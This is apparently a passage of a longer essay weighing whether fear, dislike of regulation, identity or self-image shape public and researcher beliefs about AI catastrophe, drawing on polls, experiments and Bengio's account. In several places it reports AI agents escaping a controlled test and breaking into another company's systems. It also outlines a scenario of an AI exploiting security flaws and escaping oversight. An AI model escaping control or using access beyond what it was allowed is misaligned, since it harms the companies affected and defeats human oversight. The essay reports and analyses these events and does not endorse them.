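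Trust probably matters even more for AI, because some of the people who warn about the danger also run the companies that build it. Someone who therefore dismisses the warnings as industry hype is like Dan, and a campaigner who accused them of being afraid would not learn why they disagree.

Dislike of the remedy may be the cause of climate change denial that applies most directly to AI. The halt that PauseAI wants would require extensive government control over private companies. A libertarian might deny the danger because she hates such control, and a small-business owner who relies on a chatbot might deny it because he doesn't want to lose the chatbot. People who already want governments to restrain technology companies could be too quick to believe in the danger because they like the remedy.

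Researchers could test this by adapting Campbell and Kay's experiment. Everyone would read the same argument that AI may kill or disempower humanity. Some would then read that the solution was a worldwide ban, and others that it was a prize for private companies that invent safer systems. The danger would be equally frightening in both versions, so if people who dislike regulation gave a lower probability of catastrophe after reading about the ban than after reading about the prize, their disbelief would depend partly on the remedy. The researchers would have to attribute both proposals to the same person, so that the remedy didn't change who readers thought was speaking.

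Group identity is harder to apply as an explanation for disbelief about AI, because Americans' worries about AI have not divided along party lines as their beliefs about climate change have. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Politicians from both parties also responded with alarm to Jacob Coxon's resignation. But the Pew question covers everything from lost jobs to fake videos, so it doesn't show that equal numbers in each party believe in AI catastrophe. Opinion may also have shifted since the survey.

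If the parties do hold similar views, party loyalty can't explain much of the disbelief in AI catastrophe. Other loyalties still might, such as an engineer's attachment to her profession. But the lack of a party divide wouldn't make fear a better explanation, because people may disbelieve for reasons unrelated to fear or party loyalty.

The parties could still take opposite sides later, as they did on climate change. If disbelief then rose suddenly among one party's supporters, that would suggest they were following their party, since human extinction wouldn't have become more frightening to them than to their opponents.

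## What do studies of the public show about fear and belief in AI catastrophe?

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and a large minority think it will probably cause extinction or carries a high risk of doing so. Very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. There is no sign that the public grew more doubtful in 2026, when the danger became more vivid, so it is hard to argue that the public as a whole is in denial. But the polls can't show why the remaining people doubt AI catastrophe, because pollsters didn't vary how frightened people were before asking what they believed.

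### What Americans believed in 2026

In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. 17% said AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll soon afterwards, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65%) or hacking secure computer systems (73%).

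The results depend heavily on the question. In the YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But only 27% said extinction was likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It is unlikely that half of the believers changed their minds in eight months, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording and from who took part.

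"Likely" and "high risk" are also vague, and some people may call even a small chance of extinction a high risk because so much is at stake. Still, even 27% is a lot of people to call extinction likely when superforecasters put the chance at 0.38% by the end of the century, so fear hasn't made the public more sceptical than the superforecasters.

### Worry, priorities and action

More people are concerned about extinction than expect it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. People can reasonably be concerned about something they consider unlikely, and the word "potentially" makes it easy to agree. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and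 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Worry about extinction rarely makes AI a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and named AI, so about nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off their list. Overall, 6% of voters named AI, so most of them must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

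Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That would make these voters like Priya, who believes in the danger but feels nothing. Some may be more like Owen, who prefers not to think about it. But a list of two issues is also short, and someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first however likely they think extinction is.

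People are much more willing to support action on AI than to rank it highly as a concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause but only 37% saw at least a significant risk to humanity, so many people who want a pause think the risk is moderate or have other worries about AI.

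But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. During the Cold War, 77% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and most of them did nothing about it. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes a similar attitude in Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for an AP-NORC poll. He was most worried about losing his job, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He seems to feel helpless, but he isn't denying anything.

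### Did the break-ins change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Coxon's resignation and further warnings from inside the industry followed in September. People who had heard only hypothetical stories about AI escaping human control now had a real example. If people deny a danger when it becomes more vivid, fewer should have believed in AI catastrophe after these events.

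The best before-and-after figures concern AI in general, not extinction. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September the figure was 53%. But in Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had only 1,277 participants, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

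Most of the growth in Americans' concern about AI came before the break-ins. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of that increase came in the first two years.

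YouGov has asked a more relevant question several times since 2023: how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November. MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Concern therefore fell while AI systems were improving, then rose again a year before the break-ins.

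YouGov's more recent *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The comparison spans three years, so it doesn't show how much of the change among liberals happened over the summer. Belief also differed by party in the ABC poll, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, so the agreement between the parties in Pew's 2025 survey doesn't extend to this question.

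None of these series shows the fall that widespread denial would have produced, which is mild evidence against the charge. The break-ins made AI seem more frightening and also gave people better reason to take the danger seriously, so a fall would have been hard to explain except by denial.

A rise in belief would have been much harder to interpret. Even someone who felt no fear should have raised their estimate of the risk a little on learning that AI agents had escaped a test. At the same time, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". The polls can't separate these influences.

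The average can also stay level while people's views move in opposite directions. Researchers could detect this only by interviewing the same people twice, but these polls mostly compare different samples. Some people may not have heard the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

### The message that moved people least

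*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully the message test that Emslie reported. The test compared warnings about extinction with warnings about more familiar problems. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

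Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

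Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can change things, and they struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. The first explanation comes from terror management theory. Based on that theory, they expect most people to dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

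The test's results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure fear of death or ask how likely people thought extinction was. Messages about existential risk would do badly under any of their three explanations, or if people simply found extinction by AI implausible. The method also produces only a ranking, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to sign a petition.

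Some of the results fit the death explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably brought death to mind too, yet they had a modest appeal. Messages about children did very well, and people in focus groups kept mentioning the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Internet searches about AI also rose when Raine's death was in the news, while searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely rare. People seem willing to think about death when they can imagine it happening to someone they love.

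Young adults' responses also don't fit the explanation. If people reject the message because they fear their own deaths, young adults should resist it most, since they have the most years to lose. Instead, they ranked it slightly higher than other groups did, though this is only one age group in one survey.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, which they think successfully got the public to pay attention to a danger. The film showed mass death, so the death explanation implies that viewers should have dismissed it. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience in 1983, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible, but it relies on the third explanation, that people need a personal connection to a danger. If a personal connection is enough to make people watch a film about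 the death of millions, fear of death does little to stop them from paying attention.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organization then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 31% who disagreed this time, each of whom could give several reasons.

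| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no emotions | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only two people made the point about a physical body, so the group must have had a little over 300 people, and only about ten called the idea science fiction.

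Many people disagreed with the statement without denying that AI could cause extinction. The statement was that AI should be a priority alongside two other dangers, and a person could reject that comparison while accepting that the danger from AI is real. Several people said that nuclear war or climate change was worse or more urgent, and one wrote that the changing environment "will make us extinct way way sooner than AI". This person could imagine the end of humanity, so an inability to imagine it doesn't explain their doubt about the statement.

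These answers come from 2023. One respondent thought AI couldn't be close to causing extinction because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another had written a paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and was unimpressed because nothing had happened in the 39 years since. People might answer differently now, because "not yet" is a less natural answer after AI agents have broken into a company's systems.

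The reasons people gave sound ordinary, but fear could still be behind them, because on Kunda's account people don't notice when a wish has shaped their reasoning. Someone who disbelieves in AI catastrophe because the idea is unbearable would sincerely give another reason, such as that AI only does what people program it to do. Some people did object to the mood of the warnings, including one who disliked "the fearful/pessimistic approach", but even this might just be a complaint about exaggeration.

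Campaigners can't treat ordinary reasons for disbelief as evidence of hidden fear either. Answering those reasons would be more informative. One respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why people couldn't just shut off the computer it was running on. A researcher could answer that question and see whether the respondent reconsidered or just switched to another objection, which would suggest motivated reasoning.

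### Do stories about extinction backfire?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) came closer to testing how people respond to frightening claims about AI. Some critics had argued that stories about extinction distract the public from the harm AI already does, such as making biased decisions. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits.

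The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks. If frightening stories about AI commonly led people to deny the danger, the headlines should have lowered that concern, or at least failed to raise it. They also didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms, so the critics' fear that they would distract from those harms seems to have been misplaced.

The experiments have important limits as a test of whether fear makes people disbelieve in extinction from AI. Concern isn't the same as belief, and a headline could make extinction more worrying without making it seem more likely. The headlines also told people that somebody thought AI was a catastrophic risk, so concern may have increased because of that claim and not because of any fear it aroused. A headline also may not be frightening enough to trigger denial. Someone who has spent an evening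 thinking about what extinction would mean for their children might react differently.

### Are anxious people more likely to believe?

Researchers can also test whether people who are more anxious about AI, or about death, think AI catastrophe is more likely. If they do, the anxiety may have caused the belief or resulted from it. Some people may also be pessimistic about everything, as the despairing high-school students in the 1980s may have been, and so both report more anxiety and expect worse outcomes.

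Even if fear caused all the disbelief in AI catastrophe, fear and belief could still show the same positive correlation. People who had talked themselves out of believing would be calm and score low on both fear and belief, while people who had tried and failed would score high on both.

Measuring people's general fear of death would avoid part of this problem, since few people fear death only because of AI. If the charge is right, people who fear death more should give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe. A clear negative correlation would support it somewhat, but fear of death is also related to age, religion and general anxiety, any of which might affect what people believe about AI.

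The link between knowledge of AI and concern about it is similarly hard to interpret. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Learning about AI may make people worry, worried people may read more about it, or frightened people may avoid the subject and never learn enough to be concerned. The third explanation would support the claim that fear makes people disbelieve in human extinction from AI, but nothing in the survey favours it over the other two.

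Following the same people over time would help show whether fear reduces belief. A researcher could ask people in January how frightened they were and how likely they thought AI catastrophe was, then ask again in June. Fear might have reduced belief if, among people who gave the same probability in January, those who were more frightened then gave lower probabilities in June. But another difference between the groups, such as what they read in the meantime, could also explain the result.

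### The missing experiment

We can't say from the polls and experiments on AI described so far whether fear makes people disbelieve in AI catastrophe. None of them changes how frightened people are of it while keeping their evidence the same, and then measures how likely they think it is.

In one possible experiment, everyone would read the same argument that AI may kill or disempower humanity. For the next five minutes, half would imagine what this would mean for their families, and the other half would describe an ordinary day. Everyone would then estimate the chance of such a catastrophe as a percentage, because people who felt unsure might choose the nicer answer to a yes-or-no question. If the people who had imagined their families gave lower percentages, that would support the claim that fear makes people disbelieve in the danger.

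If they gave higher percentages, the result would be less clear, because people often think an event more likely once they have pictured it, whether or not it frightens them. Researchers could avoid this problem by calming half of the participants with a slow breathing exercise after they read the argument, while the other half did an equally long puzzle. The breathing exercise wouldn't give anyone a new picture of the danger or a new reason to believe in it. If fear had been making people reject the argument, those who did the exercise should find extinction more likely than those who did the puzzle.

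## Do AI researchers turn away from the risk because it threatens their work and self-image?

Some AI researchers may resist the idea of AI catastrophe because accepting it would mean they have spent their careers on something dangerous. Yoshua Bengio thinks he was slow to face the danger partly for this reason. But he also had an ordinary reason for doubt, since he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. People are also often wrong about what caused their own opinions. Many others have publicly warned of the danger while continuing to build AI, so a threat to someone's self-image doesn't always lead to disbelief.

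This motive differs from fear of death. A researcher who doesn't fear dying could still hate to think that she had helped to kill everyone.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who has studied AI since 1986. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how he changed his mind.

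Bengio had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but hadn't fully taken in what it meant for him and his career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" about the risk of catastrophe.

He also had reasons not to worry. Human-level AI seemed very far off, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous.

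When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found cases where it produced nonsense. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed a letter calling for more caution, read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

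Bengio found the risk hard to accept. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone." He thinks most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and that human nature leads them to brush aside the thought that their work could be destructive, or to look for reassuring arguments.

But Bengio applies this explanation to both sides. He asks people who have taken strong positions, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

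### New evidence or less reluctance?

By Bengio's account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave him evidence that human-level AI was closer than he had thought, and he also became more willing to consider what his own work might lead to. Both happened within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to his change of mind.

The evidence alone might explain why researchers changed their minds. Someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years has far more reason to worry now than someone who expects it in two hundred. A researcher with no pride at stake could have read Russell's book in 2019, agreed with its logic, and become alarmed only in 2023.

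The timing of Bengio's change of mind also counts against a strong version of this claim. The thought that his work might be catastrophic should have hurt him more in 2023, when the danger seemed close, than in 2019, yet he accepted it in 2023. He writes that on some days he wishes he could brush such thoughts away, but he can't rationally reject them. This fits the experiments with electric shocks, in which people did less wishful thinking when the evidence was clearer.

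When Bengio looked for ChatGPT's failures, he may have been holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. But researchers are supposed to test new systems where they are likely to fail, and he changed his mind within months.

Reluctance may still have slowed him down. He says it never crossed his mind to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous, and a researcher less proud of the field might have asked sooner. If so, reluctance mainly affected what he paid attention to. "Looking the other way" describes avoidance better than denial, especially since he already thought the concern deserved some attention.

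Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, so all three had a similar life's work to defend. Bengio says that he and Hinton reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, while LeCun remained a sceptic. The threat to their work can't by itself explain this disagreement, because all three faced it. Loyalty to an employer might explain it, since LeCun worked at Facebook (now Meta) and Bengio stayed at a university, but Hinton had worked at Google. LeCun may instead disagree with the other two about how AI systems will behave. He has argued that AI systems won't try to preserve themselves unless people build that drive into them.

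### What sceptical researchers say

LeCun's argument appears in Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which accused AI researchers of "various forms of denial". Russell had come across the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He was surprised that a report by AI researchers had said superhuman robots were probably impossible, because he found it odd to defend a field by saying it will never reach its goal. He suspected the reason was tribalism, an urge to protect the field from attack.

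Russell is right that the argument about calculators is bad. But people often argue carelessly for things they consider obvious, so a bad argument doesn't show that the person making it is protecting their work or self-image.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in a June 2023 letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He then sought out people who were worried and asked them how it could happen. They suggested, for example, that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI system might wipe out humanity without meaning to. That October, he wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he was still unconvinced.

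Ng also ran a test, which he describes in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He gave GPT-4 a pretend control for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings but couldn't get it to start the war. This reveals little about more capable systems, but Ng was examining the danger instead of avoiding it.

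Ng, who has a lot invested in AI, complains that talk of extinction is scaring young people away from the field. Russell might call this tribalism, but anyone who loved the field and sincerely thought the warnings were false would make the same complaint.

Another researcher, levon003 (2024), describes in *AI Safety* being interviewed by two people who wanted to know which premises of the case for extinction risk seemed plausible. The researcher had seen few of the arguments before and remained sceptical, but asked the interviewers for something to read. Someone trying to avoid a painful idea would be unlikely to do that, though people who agree to such interviews are probably more curious than most.

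Sceptical experts may also know less about the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. The link was modest (r = −.23 between knowing one such idea and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks), and scepticism may explain the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to study it.

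### Can people tell why they believed something?

In a study from the 1970s, 52 shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed this and many similar results in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They concluded that when people explain their judgments, they name a plausible cause because they can't directly observe the real one.

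In another experiment they describe, women read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied details such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings, and people who hadn't read the application guessed what the effects would be.

The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were accurate about ratings of the applicant's intelligence (r = .94 for the readers and .98 for the people guessing), and neither was accurate about how much the readers had liked her. The readers seemed to have no special insight into their own judgments.

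Bengio's agreement that researchers avoid thinking about the harm their work might do adds less evidence than it seems to, because anyone could guess this explanation and he might have reached it the same way. It may still be true, since Nisbett and Wilson think people are often right about why they act as they do when the real cause is obvious.

Nisbett and Wilson did think that people know what they are feeling, in a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*. So we have good reason to believe Bengio when he says the thought was painful, but less reason to believe that the pain delayed his change of mind.

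Bengio's memory may also be unreliable. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. Bengio knows that he changed his mind, but he may remember Russell's book as more convincing than he found it at the time. If the argument seemed weak to him in 2019, he had less reason to avoid thinking about it.

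Bengio told the story with a different emphasis in a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said that he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that "love, not fear" changed his mind. His 2023 essay also mentions his grandchild, but it gives much more space to ChatGPT and to his new estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. Both accounts could be accurate, though Nisbett and Wilson would expect his explanation to become more conventional over time.

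People seem to understand some of their everyday choices much better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent, each with nine listed features, and then say how much each feature had mattered to them. On average, their answers correlated at r = .80 or more with the importance that their choices implied. The participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. But they had made those choices minutes earlier and knew which features to consider, while Bengio was explaining a change of mind that took months and had no list of possible reasons to work from.

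People who changed their minds are also an unrepresentative group. Suppose 100 researchers read Russell's book in 2019, all of them found it threatening, and ChatGPT later convinced 20 of them. Those 20 would need to explain why they had missed something that now seemed obvious, and reluctance to believe it would be a natural explanation. The other 80 wouldn't think they had missed anything, so we would read 20 accounts of reluctance even if reluctance had delayed no one. The selection could also hide a real effect, because the researchers whose self-image most influenced their beliefs might never change their minds, and so never write about it.

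### Insiders who see the danger and keep building

On July 28, 2026, employees of companies that build the most advanced AI systems published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

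Signing the letter doesn't prove that someone believes in AI catastrophe. The letter, as reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, begins by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Someone could have signed it out of worry about cyberattacks or the concentration of power. The signatories are also a small part of these companies' staff.

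The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is better evidence because it explicitly mentioned extinction. Goudarzi (2023) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. Their companies have kept building more capable systems since.

Altman also had a more personal reason to face the danger in July 2026, after OpenAI's own agents broke into other companies' systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said that AI development might need to slow to give society time to adapt. He did not play the incident down, which suggests that a threat to self-image does not always lead to denial.

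Chief executives may not believe everything they say in public. A warning that AI could destroy humanity also advertises how powerful a company's products are. Hinton is harder to dismiss on these grounds. When Ng suggested that large technology companies were promoting the idea that AI could cause extinction, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

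Assuming the warnings are sincere, people who believe in the danger can have several reasons to keep building AI. If OpenAI stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, and OpenAI's researchers might think they had given up their influence without making anyone safer. Others may think that careful people should be the ones to build powerful AI, or that its benefits justify the risk. Some of these reasons may be excuses, but they let researchers think well of themselves without denying the danger. Believing in the danger may even improve a researcher's self-image, if she sees herself as one of the few people responsible enough to handle it.

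So a threatened self-image doesn't have to lead to disbelief, because researchers have other ways to protect it. Guilt didn't clearly increase denial in the climate experiment with the $20 either, though keeping $20 threatens someone's self-image much less than having a harmful career does. Disbelief may still appeal to researchers who can't find another way to justify their work.

If self-image were the main cause of disbelief, we might expect the people who build the most capable systems to be the most sceptical, since they would bear the most blame. But many of them have called for ways to slow down. Some of these companies attracted people who already took the danger seriously, though, which could hide an effect of self-image. It is also hard to know what the employees who didn't sign believe. If Hinton felt he had to leave Google to speak freely, others may believe in the danger but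 keep quiet.

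## Could fear or a need for meaning explain belief in AI catastrophe?

Some critics argue that people believe in AI catastrophe because they are anxious, because clever machines threaten their status, or because they want an important part in a story about the end of the world. Research on end-of-the-world beliefs gives the last idea some support, since expecting the end can comfort people as well as frighten them. But belief in AI catastrophe differs from religious prophecy in important ways, and nobody has shown that fear or a need for meaning causes it.

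### Both charges on one podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the work:

1. They summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. Two models separately broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one.
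3. The models labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the points where the arguments conflicted.
5. They grouped together arguments that relied on the same causal story.

Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries that models had also written, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries.

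Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on AI safety, partly because researchers and institutions find the risks unsettling. But two speakers said people had learned to fear AI from a century of stories about robot uprisings. One said the talk of extinction came from men in science who were used to being the cleverest person in the room, and one compared it to a new religion.

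These psychological explanations were minor themes. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, and 10 made the most common optimistic one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Fewer than six speakers may have blamed fear, because the models put denial in the same category as complacency.

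We can't tell from the counts which charge is true, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why people hold their opinions. But they found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements over existential risk were about causes and forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Only 11% were about values. So the two sides have plenty to discuss without speculating about each other's motives.

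### Religion, status and science fiction

The technology investor Marc Andreessen, a guest on the podcast, argued that the case for AI catastrophe is religious speculation and not science because it contains no testable claims. According to the models' version of his reasoning, he also thought the case was contradictory because it involved an AI powerful enough to destroy the world but so limited that bugs in its code could derail it.

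Eliezer Yudkowsky, interviewed separately, described how a catastrophe might happen. An AI system trained on computers connected to the internet could find security flaws, escape to computers that people watch less closely, and improve itself there until it could kill everyone. Nobody can safely test the last step, but researchers can test some of the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test in 2026.

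Even if Andreessen is right that the argument is bad, believers may have accepted it for reasons unrelated to a religious need. A real danger can also resemble a religious story. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* notes that scholars have described concern about climate change as a "secular or green eschatology", meaning a belief about the end of things, but the planet is warming regardless. An interview in Nautilus, *What doomsday prophecies say about us*, dates the idea that humans could cause an apocalypse to the 1940s and 1950s, when the nuclear arms race made it possible.

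The claim about status can be tested to a limited extent. If clever men resent being overtaken by machines, men should be more pessimistic about AI than women, and academics should be more pessimistic than people whose standing depends less on being clever. Among the podcast's guests, women were less likely than men to reach a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one, as expected. But people in creative work and the media were more likely than academics to do so, which is the opposite of what the claim implies. These results cover every kind of AI risk, from lost jobs to extinction, and nobody measured whether the guests felt their status was under threat.

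Science fiction could make people more or less likely to believe in AI catastrophe. *Terminator* may help people imagine a robot uprising, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss the idea, as a few people did when Rethink Priorities asked why they disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction.

Anxiety is a more plausible cause, at least among the general public. Frightened people tend to give higher estimates of risk, and some people expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment. But belief can also come before fear, as it did for Joep Meindertsma. Fear of AI can't have caused his belief, though it may have strengthened it later.

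### Who expects the world to end?

The best evidence on end-of-the-world beliefs comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, followed by a survey of 1,409 American adults. They published their hypothesis and analysis plan before the survey, which included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

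Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people who say the world will end mean that humanity will die out, while others mean that civilization will collapse or be transformed, sometimes into a utopia.

The researchers used a 25-item questionnaire to measure five parts of these beliefs: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

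Each American then answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme measures against it: spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

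Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) and the UCI School of Social Ecology report these patterns:

| Belief about the end of the world | What people who held it tended to think |
|---|---|
| It is close | Global risks are more severe, and extreme action is more acceptable |
| Humans will cause it | Global risks are more severe, and extreme action is more acceptable |
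| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Extreme action is less acceptable |
| I have some influence over it | Both the risks and extreme action are more acceptable |
| It will ultimately be good | Both the risks and extreme action are more acceptable |

The last result puzzled the researchers, since people who look forward to the end have little obvious reason to prevent it. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking didn't explain it.

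Together, the five beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, according to StudyFinds. They still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset. So these beliefs aren't just a sign of an anxious temperament, though anxiety could have helped produce them. The survey can't show whether expecting the end makes people take global risks more seriously, or the reverse. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* says the researchers didn't test the link with global risks in Canada.

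The survey provides little evidence about AI in particular. Only about 280 people would have answered the questions about technological risks, and AI was one example of these, alongside disinformation. Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks "like climate change, pandemics or AI" as more severe and fear them more. Someone who already expects the end may readily accept AI as its cause, but the survey had no question about whether AI would kill everyone.

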